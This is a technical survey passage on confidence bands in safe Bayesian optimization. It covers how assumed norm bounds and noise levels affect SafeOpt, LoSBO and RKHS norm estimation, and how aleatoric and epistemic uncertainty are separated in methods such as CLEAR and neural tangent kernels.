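Every band so far needs a norm bound B and a noise parameter σ_M, and an engineer who doesn't know the function has to choose both. A separated band shows where a mistake in either number matters. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the running example, with one reading and ϱ fixed at 0.1. The separated band is the pointwise one, and the merged band is Abbasi-Yadkori's.

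| Assumed values | Separated, at the measured input | Separated, at distance 2 | Merged, at the measured input | Merged, at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 5, σ_M = 0.1 | 0.436 | 5.01 | 0.925 | 9.29 |
| B = 2, σ_M = 0.1 | 0.406 | 2.01 | 0.626 | 6.29 |
| B = 5, σ_M = 0.2 | 0.822 | 5.01 | 1.35 | 13.6 |

Lowering B from 5 to 2 narrows the separated band by 60 percent at distance 2, but by only 0.03 at the measured input. Doubling the noise level nearly doubles the band's width at the measured input, but adds only 0.007 at distance 2. At every input, the lower B narrows the merged band by 32 percent and the higher noise level widens it by 46 percent, so the merged band's width does not show which assumption matters where.

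Data can check the noise level much better than B, the bound on the function's norm. If the noise is Gaussian, 20 readings at one safe setting give its standard deviation with a standard error of about 16 percent. Finite data give only a lower limit on the norm, because the function may have any number of narrow bumps between the measured inputs. For example, a noise-free reading of 3 at input zero proves that the norm is at least 3, but the norm could still be 1,000.

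### What happened when B was guessed

In their 2024 study of SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues tested how a wrong B affects safety. They drew 100 random functions of norm 10 and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each, for 20 steps per run. They computed the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with δ = 0.01, using values of B that were too small, correct or too large. The table also includes the common constant β = 2 and LoSBO, the alternative they propose. Final performance is the function's value at the algorithm's estimated best input, as a percentage of the distance from the safety threshold to the maximum.

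| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so an average of 0.859 percent, though below the permitted 1 percent, does not show that the guess B = 2.5 is good enough. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs tried an unsafe input, and an engineer with only one function cannot tell whether it is typical.

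Choosing a very large B avoids this danger but can stop the search altogether. Merging probably causes much of this problem, though the study did not test an unmerged band. With the experiments' noise limit of 0.01 and ϱ = 0.1, the merged half-width at the measured input after one reading is 0.29 for B = 2.5, 1.03 for B = 10 and 2.03 for B = 20. The unmerged band has the same guarantee, and its half-widths are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.24. At that input, the unmerged band with B = 20, twice the true norm, is narrower than the merged band with B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm. The width near the data matters most because SafeOpt uses its band only at inputs it has already certified.

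A wrong kernel can also make B wrong. Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times too long. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, this can make a function's norm up to eight times as large, so B = 10 may be too small. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe trials in 12.57 percent of all runs and in 9.43 percent of runs on the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but both are far above 1 percent.

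### Safety from a slope limit instead of B

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns an engineer's practical knowledge into a numerical value for B. Their alternative, *Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization* or LoSBO, needs a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the noise. If f must stay above a threshold h, a reading y_i at x_i certifies every input x with

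y_i − E − L·|x − x_i| ≥ h.

The reading overstates f(x_i) by at most E, and f falls by at most L per unit of distance, so every certified input is certain to be safe, even when inputs are chosen adaptively. Gaussian process regression only chooses which certified input to try next. A poor kernel or multiplier can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the engineer is free to tune β.

This rule also separates the two errors, with E covering the noise in the reading and L·|x − x_i| covering the exploration error. In the experiments E was 0.02, so the certified lower limit at a measured input was 0.02 below the reading. The merged band with the correct B extended 1.03 below its estimate after one reading. LoSBO's better results may therefore come as much from separating the errors as from dropping B.

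Knowing L is a weaker requirement than knowing B. For the running example's kernel, B = 5 implies the slope never exceeds 7.07, but a function with tiny, rapid ripples can have a small slope and a very large norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* warns that finding such a limit is not trivial either. In the experiments, L was 1.1 times the largest slope of the true function, which an engineer would not know. LoSBO also uses each reading separately, so repeated readings do not average out the noise.

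### Estimating B with random functions

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm bound B but estimates it from the readings. At each step, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that could have produced the data, each a weighted sum of about 500 kernel bumps. It weights the bumps at the measured inputs so that the function passes through the readings minus simulated noise. The other bumps have random centres and random weights between −1 and 1. The algorithm computes each function's norm exactly, discards roughly the 78 largest norms, and uses the largest remaining one as B. A neural network's estimate can raise this value but not lower it.

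The number 78 follows from two probabilities, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. If the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones, B is large enough with probability at least 1 − γ. This statement itself can fail if the 1,000 random functions happen to be unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most κ. Bad noise has its own probability, δ = 0.01, in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound. With confidence 1 − κ, the band then contains the function with probability at least

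(1 − γ)(1 − δ) = 0.891.

Nearly all the permitted risk therefore comes from a wrong B. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two failures are independent, although B is estimated from the same noisy readings. Adding the two risks does not require independence and gives almost the same figure, 0.89. Although the risks are separate here, the band still combines exploration error and noise-induced error, so a cautious estimate of B widens it even at measured inputs.

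Only part of the estimate comes from the data. Let s be the function of smallest norm that passes through the noise-corrected readings, and let r be what remains of the random bumps after removing the part that bumps at the measured inputs can reproduce. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of the random function is ‖s‖² + ‖r‖². The data determine ‖s‖, which is the lower limit described above. The size of r depends on where the readings are and on the chosen distribution of weights, but not on the outputs. With 500 random weights and no data, ‖r‖² averages about 167, giving a norm of about 13. The method therefore adds a preset allowance for unseen complexity, which shrinks as readings fill the domain.

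Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their main assumption puts a prior on f, since a real function is fixed and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They tested the estimate on 200 functions, and it was too small for two of them, well within the permitted 10 percent. The functions had norms between 1 and 10, all below the initial typical value of 13, so the test provides little evidence about more complex functions.

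The paper also claims that the same γ covers all steps jointly, which does not follow from the assumption. Suppose the norm is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each step reveals the next binary digit of the norm. After any given step, the norm lies below the 90 percent point of the remaining range with probability 0.9. But over many steps, it is almost certain to lie above the current 90 percent point at least once. A valid version would divide γ among the steps, which requires more random functions.

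In a synthetic test with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt explored too little with B = 25 and tried unsafe inputs with B = 1, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. The new algorithm also stayed safe while improving pretrained controllers in six simulated tasks with up to eight parameters, and while tuning two gains on a real Furuta pendulum over 30 iterations. But in the comparisons with SafeOpt, it also used smaller local regions with their own norm estimates, so the results do not show how much estimating B helped on its own.

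*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* drops B altogether. It samples functions and noise together, and uses the highest and lowest sampled values at each input as the band's edges. The method also works for functions with jumps, but the guarantee again requires f to behave like a draw from the sampling model.

### Norm bounds for a fixed function

For some function spaces, one can bound the norm from noisy data without assuming that f is random. *Band-limited* functions contain no frequencies above a known limit, and their squared norm in the corresponding RKHS is the integral of f(x)². *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions by Improved Norm Bounds* (Csáji and Horváth, 2025) refines a method that uses this fact. If the inputs are random draws from a known density p, the average of f(x_i)²/p(x_i) estimates the integral.

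Noise hides the values f(x_i), so the method first constructs an ellipsoid that contains all of them with probability at least 1 − β. (This β is a probability, not a multiplier.) It then finds the largest average that any point in the ellipsoid allows, and adds

C·√( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

for n readings. The total exceeds ‖f‖² with probability at least 1 − α − β. The final band contains every value compatible with both the ellipsoid and the norm bound, and it holds at all inputs at once with the same probability. As in the random-function method, α limits the risk of a wrong norm and β the risk of bad noise.

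The constant C comes from the assumption that f(x)² ≤ C·p(x) everywhere. Since p integrates to 1, this already implies ‖f‖² ≤ C, so the method starts from a known norm bound and uses data to tighten it. For α = 0.1, the added term is 0.15C with 50 readings and 0.05C with 500. In 100 noise-free trials, a randomized version of this term gave tighter bounds with few readings, and a term based on the observed variance gave tighter bounds with many. The method cannot be applied directly to safe optimization because it requires inputs drawn at random from a density that is positive everywhere, including at unsafe inputs.

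Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm from noise-free data. They interpolate the function at increasingly dense sets of inputs and extrapolate the interpolants' growing norms to their limit. For kernels of finite smoothness, they prove how fast the gap to that limit must shrink if the function is somewhat smoother than the RKHS requires. The result is rigorous for infinitely many points but heuristic for any finite number. One of their two algorithms aims for an upper bound. In 15 of 16 tests with a known norm, its estimate was equal to the true norm or at most 0.5 percent above it, and in the other it was 0.002 percent too low. The method needs a dense grid of safe, noise-free readings, so it suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as a slow control law that one wants to replace with a faster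 approximation. It does not cover the running example's kernel, which is infinitely smooth.

### Replacing the noise parameter

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, replace σ_M with limits from simulated noise. For each reading, their algorithm draws many noise values and takes the largest absolute value as the limit. The noise can have heavy tails and vary with the input, but the engineer must know the norm of f and a noise distribution to sample from. The resulting band is merged, and its multiplier grows like √t because it sums the squared limits of all the readings.

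A method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 needs neither B nor the noise level. As *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes it, the algorithm counts unsafe trials and makes the safe set more conservative when their share exceeds a chosen rate. It can detect that its band is too narrow only after a trial breaks the safety limit, so it is unsuitable where a single failure would destroy the machine. The count of unsafe trials also cannot show whether B or the noise level was wrong.

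### Whether merging can hide a wrong B

The spare width in a merged band can make up for a guess at B that is too small. Let B′ be the engineer's guess and m the noise part of Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier. For ϱ = σ_M, the pointwise separated half-width is at most √(B² + 3.90²)·σ(x), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. With inputs fixed in advance, the merged band therefore keeps the pointwise guarantee at every input if B′ + m is at least √(B² + 3.90²). In the example, m is 4.29 after one reading and the true norm can be as large as 5, so any guess above 2.05 is enough. With a guess of 2.05, a separated band has a half-width of 2.06 at distance 2, where the error can reach 5.

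Merging can also hide a wrong noise level. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 and the engineer assumes 0.1, the separated band fails at the measured input about 3 percent of the time, instead of at most 0.1 percent. The merged band's half-width there is still 4.7 times the standard deviation of the noise-induced error, mainly because its exploration term is ten times larger than necessary.

This protection is accidental, because m depends on the noise, δ and the readings, not on how uncertain B is. Suppose the engineer buys a sensor with a tenth of the noise, updates σ_M and leaves ϱ at 0.1. Then m falls to 0.43 and the smallest adequate guess rises from 2.05 to 4.59, so the old guess is no longer safe. The SafeOpt experiments with B = 2.5 had a similar problem. Under the stated settings, m was about 0.4 after one reading and at most about 1 after twenty, far too little to cover the gap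 between B and the true norm of 10.

The spare width also does not scale with B. If the true norm is 50 and the guess is 20, the multiplier after one reading is 24.3 but would have to be 50.2. When earlier noise influences the choice of inputs, the band may need its larger multiplier to cover the noise itself, as in Hu and Simchi-Levi's worst-case design.

An engineer who doubts B can get more reliable protection by raising B in a separated band. In the example, doubling B to 10 widens the pointwise band by only 0.05 at the measured input. At distance 2, where there are no data, it doubles the half-width to 10 to allow for a more complex function.

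## Separating the two uncertainties in neural networks

A neural network has no fixed kernel and no known norm bound, so the bounds above do not apply to it directly. Researchers usually estimate a network's uncertainty from its own outputs or from disagreement among several networks, and check the result against noisy readings. Many methods therefore produce an interval for the next reading instead of a region for the function f.

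### Regions for the function and intervals for the next reading

A *prediction interval* must contain a new reading with a stated probability, so it has to allow for the noise in that reading, which a confidence region for f does not. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, a 95 percent prediction interval cannot be narrower than ±0.196, however much data there is.

Whether a safety check should allow for fresh noise depends on where the noise enters. If the noise comes from the sensor and the limit applies to f, allowing for it needlessly rules out safe settings. If the noise moves the machine itself, the check must allow for it because it is part of the next state.

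A prediction interval still gives some information about f. An interval that misses f(x) lies entirely above or below it, so if the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, the interval has at most a 50 percent chance of containing a new reading at x. Intervals that contain 95 percent of new readings on average can then miss f at no more than 10 percent of inputs on average. This bound holds only for inputs drawn from the distribution used to average the coverage, and a safe optimizer selects its inputs differently.

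A common approach is to train an *ensemble*, a set of networks that each predict a mean and a variance. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard split, in which the average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic uncertainty. This separates noise in new observations from error in the estimate, but it does not separate exploration error from noise-induced error, since both are part of the error in the estimate.

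### CLEAR: one multiplier for each uncertainty

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, give each uncertainty its own multiplier. Their prediction interval is

f̂(x) ± ( γ₁a(x) + γ₂e(x) ),

where f̂(x) is the estimate, a(x) the aleatoric width and e(x) the epistemic width. Both widths can differ between the upper and lower sides. The algorithm has four steps:

1. It refits the best of several candidate models on 100 random resamples of the training data. The median prediction becomes f̂(x), and the spread of the predictions gives e(x).
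2. It fits *quantile regressions*, which estimate the value that a given share of readings stay below, to the residuals y_i − f̂(x_i). The distance from the median to a high or low quantile gives a(x).
3. For each of about 4,000 ratios λ = γ₂/γ₁ between 0 and 100, it finds the smallest γ₁ whose intervals contain the required share of held-out readings.
4. It keeps the ratio with the lowest *quantile loss*. For a 95 percent interval, this loss is proportional to the width plus 40 times the distance by which a reading falls outside.

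The main test used 17 real regression datasets, each randomly split ten times. The candidate models were decision-tree and additive models, not networks. The table shows how much worse the intervals were when they used only one of the two uncertainties. The interval widths are those needed for 95 percent coverage on the test data.

| Interval | Extra width compared with CLEAR | Extra quantile loss |
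|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread only | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Quantile regression on the outputs | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| Quantile regression on the residuals | 3% | 9.4% |

CLEAR's intervals are roughly 15, 22 and 3 percent narrower. Adding the epistemic term to the residual version narrows the intervals by only 3 percent, so most of the advantage over ordinary quantile regression comes from fitting the residuals. In a separate test with neural networks, CLEAR reduced the average width by 28.6 percent compared with an ensemble and by 13.4 percent compared with a quantile-regression network.

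These figures do not measure how much a common multiplier hurts performance, because each competitor in the table leaves out one uncertainty. Azizi and colleagues observe that fixing λ = 1, which puts both uncertainties under one multiplier, could improve results marginally if the right balance were known in advance. They defend the second multiplier mainly as protection when one of the two estimates has the wrong scale. On 14 of the 17 datasets, CLEAR also beat both versions of an earlier method that fixes γ₁ = 1, though part of that gain again comes from fitting the residuals.

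The calibrated multipliers do not measure the two uncertainties reliably either. In a test on house prices, the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric width was 0.03 with two predictors, 7.7 with all 80, and 250 with all 80 but only a fifth of the training data. These increases make sense, since more predictors explain more of the scatter and less data leaves the model less certain. But with all predictors and all the data, CLEAR multiplied the aleatoric width by 0.13 and the epistemic width by about 1.9, which leaves only 11 percent of the interval for noise. This is probably because models fitted to resampled data also disagree more where the readings are noisier, so calibration can use their spread to cover the noise. The term γ₂e(x) alone therefore does not give a calibrated region for f.

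### What CLEAR's coverage guarantee covers

The default version of CLEAR has no coverage guarantee for a finite amount of data, because it chooses both multipliers with the same held-out readings. A modified version chooses λ and γ₁ with separate readings. Its interval contains a new reading with probability at least 1 − α, provided the new reading and the calibration readings are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

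The probability is an average over inputs and possible calibration sets, so a 95 percent guarantee can hold even if the intervals always fail at 5 percent of inputs. No method can guarantee coverage at every input for every possible distribution unless its intervals are infinitely wide. Azizi and colleagues prove that CLEAR approaches the right coverage at each fixed input as the data grow without limit. The epistemic term vanishes in that limit, so the proof does not apply to cases where that term matters most.

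Judging intervals by average width can also favor ones that cover too many readings at some inputs and too few at others. In one of the paper's examples, readings spread evenly between −1 and 1 at half the inputs and between −2 and 2 at the other half. Intervals that cover 90 percent of readings in each half have an average width of 2.7. Intervals that cover every reading in the less noisy half and only 80 percent in the noisier half have the same overall coverage but an average width of 2.6. CLEAR selects λ by quantile loss to avoid this.

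In simulations with 5,000 data points and a target of 90 percent, quantile regression on the residuals covered too few readings where data were sparse. The ensemble alone covered slightly too few where data were dense, and its intervals became much too wide outside the data. CLEAR stayed close to the target throughout, which is the best evidence in the paper for using both terms. However, there is no guarantee far from the training data. Without an assumption such as a norm bound, an unknown function could change abruptly beyond the data, or the models in an ensemble could agree on the same wrong extrapolation.

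### How often the two estimates are entangled

Separate multipliers help only if the two estimates respond to different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this for image classifiers. The usual split for classifiers divides the entropy of the averaged prediction into two parts. The average entropy of the individual predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the remainder, which reflects disagreement among those predictions, counts as epistemic.

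On the ImageNet dataset, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods to which the split applied. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but this is estimated to explain a correlation of at most 0.45. A pair of unrelated estimators did much better, with a correlation of only 0.15. One measured how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, and the other was the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier's output. However, the distance measure had been trained to detect the same kind and strength of image corruption used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became stronger.

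Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used distinct methods for the two uncertainties and still found a rank correlation of 0.91 between them for one Bayesian network. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model, but 0.312 for a model trained from scratch. On three datasets, *HybridFlow* (2025), a regression method, had the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation of the methods compared.

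The correlation between the two uncertainties is, alone, a poor test of whether a method separates them. Suppose the inputs are far apart, with a hundred readings at each, and the noise level varies from input to input. The standard deviation of the estimate is then about a tenth of the local noise level, so a perfect method would report two uncertainties with a rank correlation of 1. A method that returned random numbers would score better on this test, because its correlation would be near zero.

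A better test compares each estimate with a known true value. This is impossible on the most commonly used regression datasets because their true noise levels are unknown, as *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) therefore built 13 datasets with known targets. Depending on the method, the average rank correlation with the true value ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Estimates with low entanglement could still be inaccurate. The epistemic estimates were also only weakly related to the excess error at individual inputs, which a safety check needs to predict.

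The errors can also be unsafe. In a small example in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), a network underestimated its epistemic uncertainty where the noise was high. A cautious policy that relied on this estimate would make the least allowance for epistemic error in the noisiest regions.

### What the network needs to see

A single prediction is not enough to separate the two uncertainties. A classifier may predict fifty-fifty because the outcome is a fair coin toss or because the classifier has learned nothing about the outcome. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that no function of the predictive distribution can distinguish these cases.

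Training a network with explicit targets for aleatoric uncertainty can help separate the two uncertainties. In a text-classification test in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), removing the part of the network that learned from these targets reduced the aleatoric correlation from 0.785 to 0.356 and left the epistemic correlation unchanged.

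For regression, *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) trains a network on two outputs for each input. The network predicts one output, then predicts the other given the first. The noise in the two outputs is independent, so any correlation between them must come from uncertainty about the function. In the running example, two future readings at the measured input have a correlation of 0.50 after one reading there and 0.01 after a hundred. At distance 2, the correlation is 0.99. When trained on only one output per input, the network could not separate the two uncertainties. Even with two outputs, its predicted variance far from the data was not very informative. The method also does not separate exploration error from noise-induced error, because both affect the two future readings equally.

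Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the problem lies partly in the definitions, because researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the scatter in the data, the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, or the average entropy of a model's current predictions. The usual entropy formula only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and with little data the estimate can be badly wrong.

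For example, suppose a model considers every bias of a coin equally likely. Before the first toss, the total entropy is 1 bit, and the formula assigns 0.72 bits to aleatoric and 0.28 to epistemic uncertainty. If the coin always lands heads, enough tosses would remove the whole bit. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute entanglement to the fact that both estimates come from the same incomplete knowledge and so share its errors. They propose starting from the decision and its loss, and defining reducible uncertainty for a particular learning method and way of collecting data.

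### The link to kernels

The exact split from kernel regression also applies to very wide networks. Let J(x) be the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The *neural tangent kernel* is k(x,x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ. In the limit of infinite width, this kernel stays constant during training, and the network behaves like a linear model in its weights.

Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, add a penalty β‖θ − θ₀‖² to the mean squared error, where θ₀ holds the starting weights. After training on N readings, the network's output is

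f₀(x) + h(x)ᵀ(y − **f**₀),

where f₀ is the untrained network and **f**₀ contains its outputs at the measured inputs. The weight vector h(x) is the one from kernel ridge regression with ϱ² = Nβ. Their proof assumed that the penalized network stays close to linear throughout training. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, proved this for sufficiently wide networks.

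The 2024 paper also computes the posterior variance by training additional networks, using the identity

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − h(x)ᵀKh(x) − ϱ²‖h(x)‖².

The last term can be estimated by training networks on pure noise of variance ϱ². Each network's output minus its initial output is a sum of that noise weighted by h(x), and the average square of this difference approaches ϱ²‖h(x)‖². For ϱ = σ_M, this is the variance of the noise-induced error that Faulwasser and Molodchyk derived for kernels.

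The paper suggests that one can often omit this term and accept an upper bound on the variance. But the term is subtracted, so omitting it doubles the noise part instead of removing it. At the measured input in the running example, the standard deviation rises from 0.0995 to 0.140. Subtracting the term twice would leave only the exploration part, with a standard deviation of 0.0099. The paper's only experiment, a regression with one input variable, used five additional networks and none trained on noise, so it did not test the estimate that a separated band would need.

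The formula for the trained network also implies that networks trained on the same readings y from different starting weights differ only through f₀(x) − h(x)ᵀ**f**₀. This has the same form as the exploration error, with f₀ in place of f. If the untrained networks varied according to the tangent kernel, the variance of the trained networks' predictions would be exactly σ̃²(x). At the measured input in the example, their spread would be 0.0099, even though noise shifts all of them together by a random amount with standard deviation 0.099. In general the untrained networks follow a different kernel, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note that the spread of the trained networks is not the posterior variance. Training each network on resampled data, as CLEAR does, makes the spread reflect some of the noise-induced error.

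### The missing norm bound

The tangent kernel supplies σ̃(x) and ‖h(x)‖, but a separated confidence region also needs B, the bound on the norm of f. For a wide network, this norm is the smallest distance the linear model's weights must move, starting from an output of zero, to reproduce f exactly. The distance they move while fitting the readings is not an upper bound on the norm. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel also changes during training, which can invalidate B, as with deep kernels.

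Some control methods assume the missing guarantee instead. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, developed an algorithm that learns how a system moves by steering it towards states where the model is uncertain. They assume that |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) holds for all inputs and all rounds of learning at once. The planner treats this band separately from the random noise in the system's motion, and scores each visited state by

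ln(1 + σ²(x)/σ_M²).

A state that the model has fully learned should score zero. If the network treats the noise there as epistemic uncertainty and outputs σ = σ_M, the state keeps scoring ln 2, and the planner may return to it without learning anything.

Gaussian processes satisfy the assumption for a rich class of functions. For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues rely on calibration, which they say works very well in practice. But calibration compares predictions with noisy readings, so it can hardly detect a small error in f. If the estimate of f has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the noise has one of 0.1, the total standard deviation is 0.1005. A network that reported no epistemic uncertainty would predict 0.1000. With one reading at each of many inputs, it would take about 20,000 readings just to reduce the standard error of the measured total to the size of this difference.
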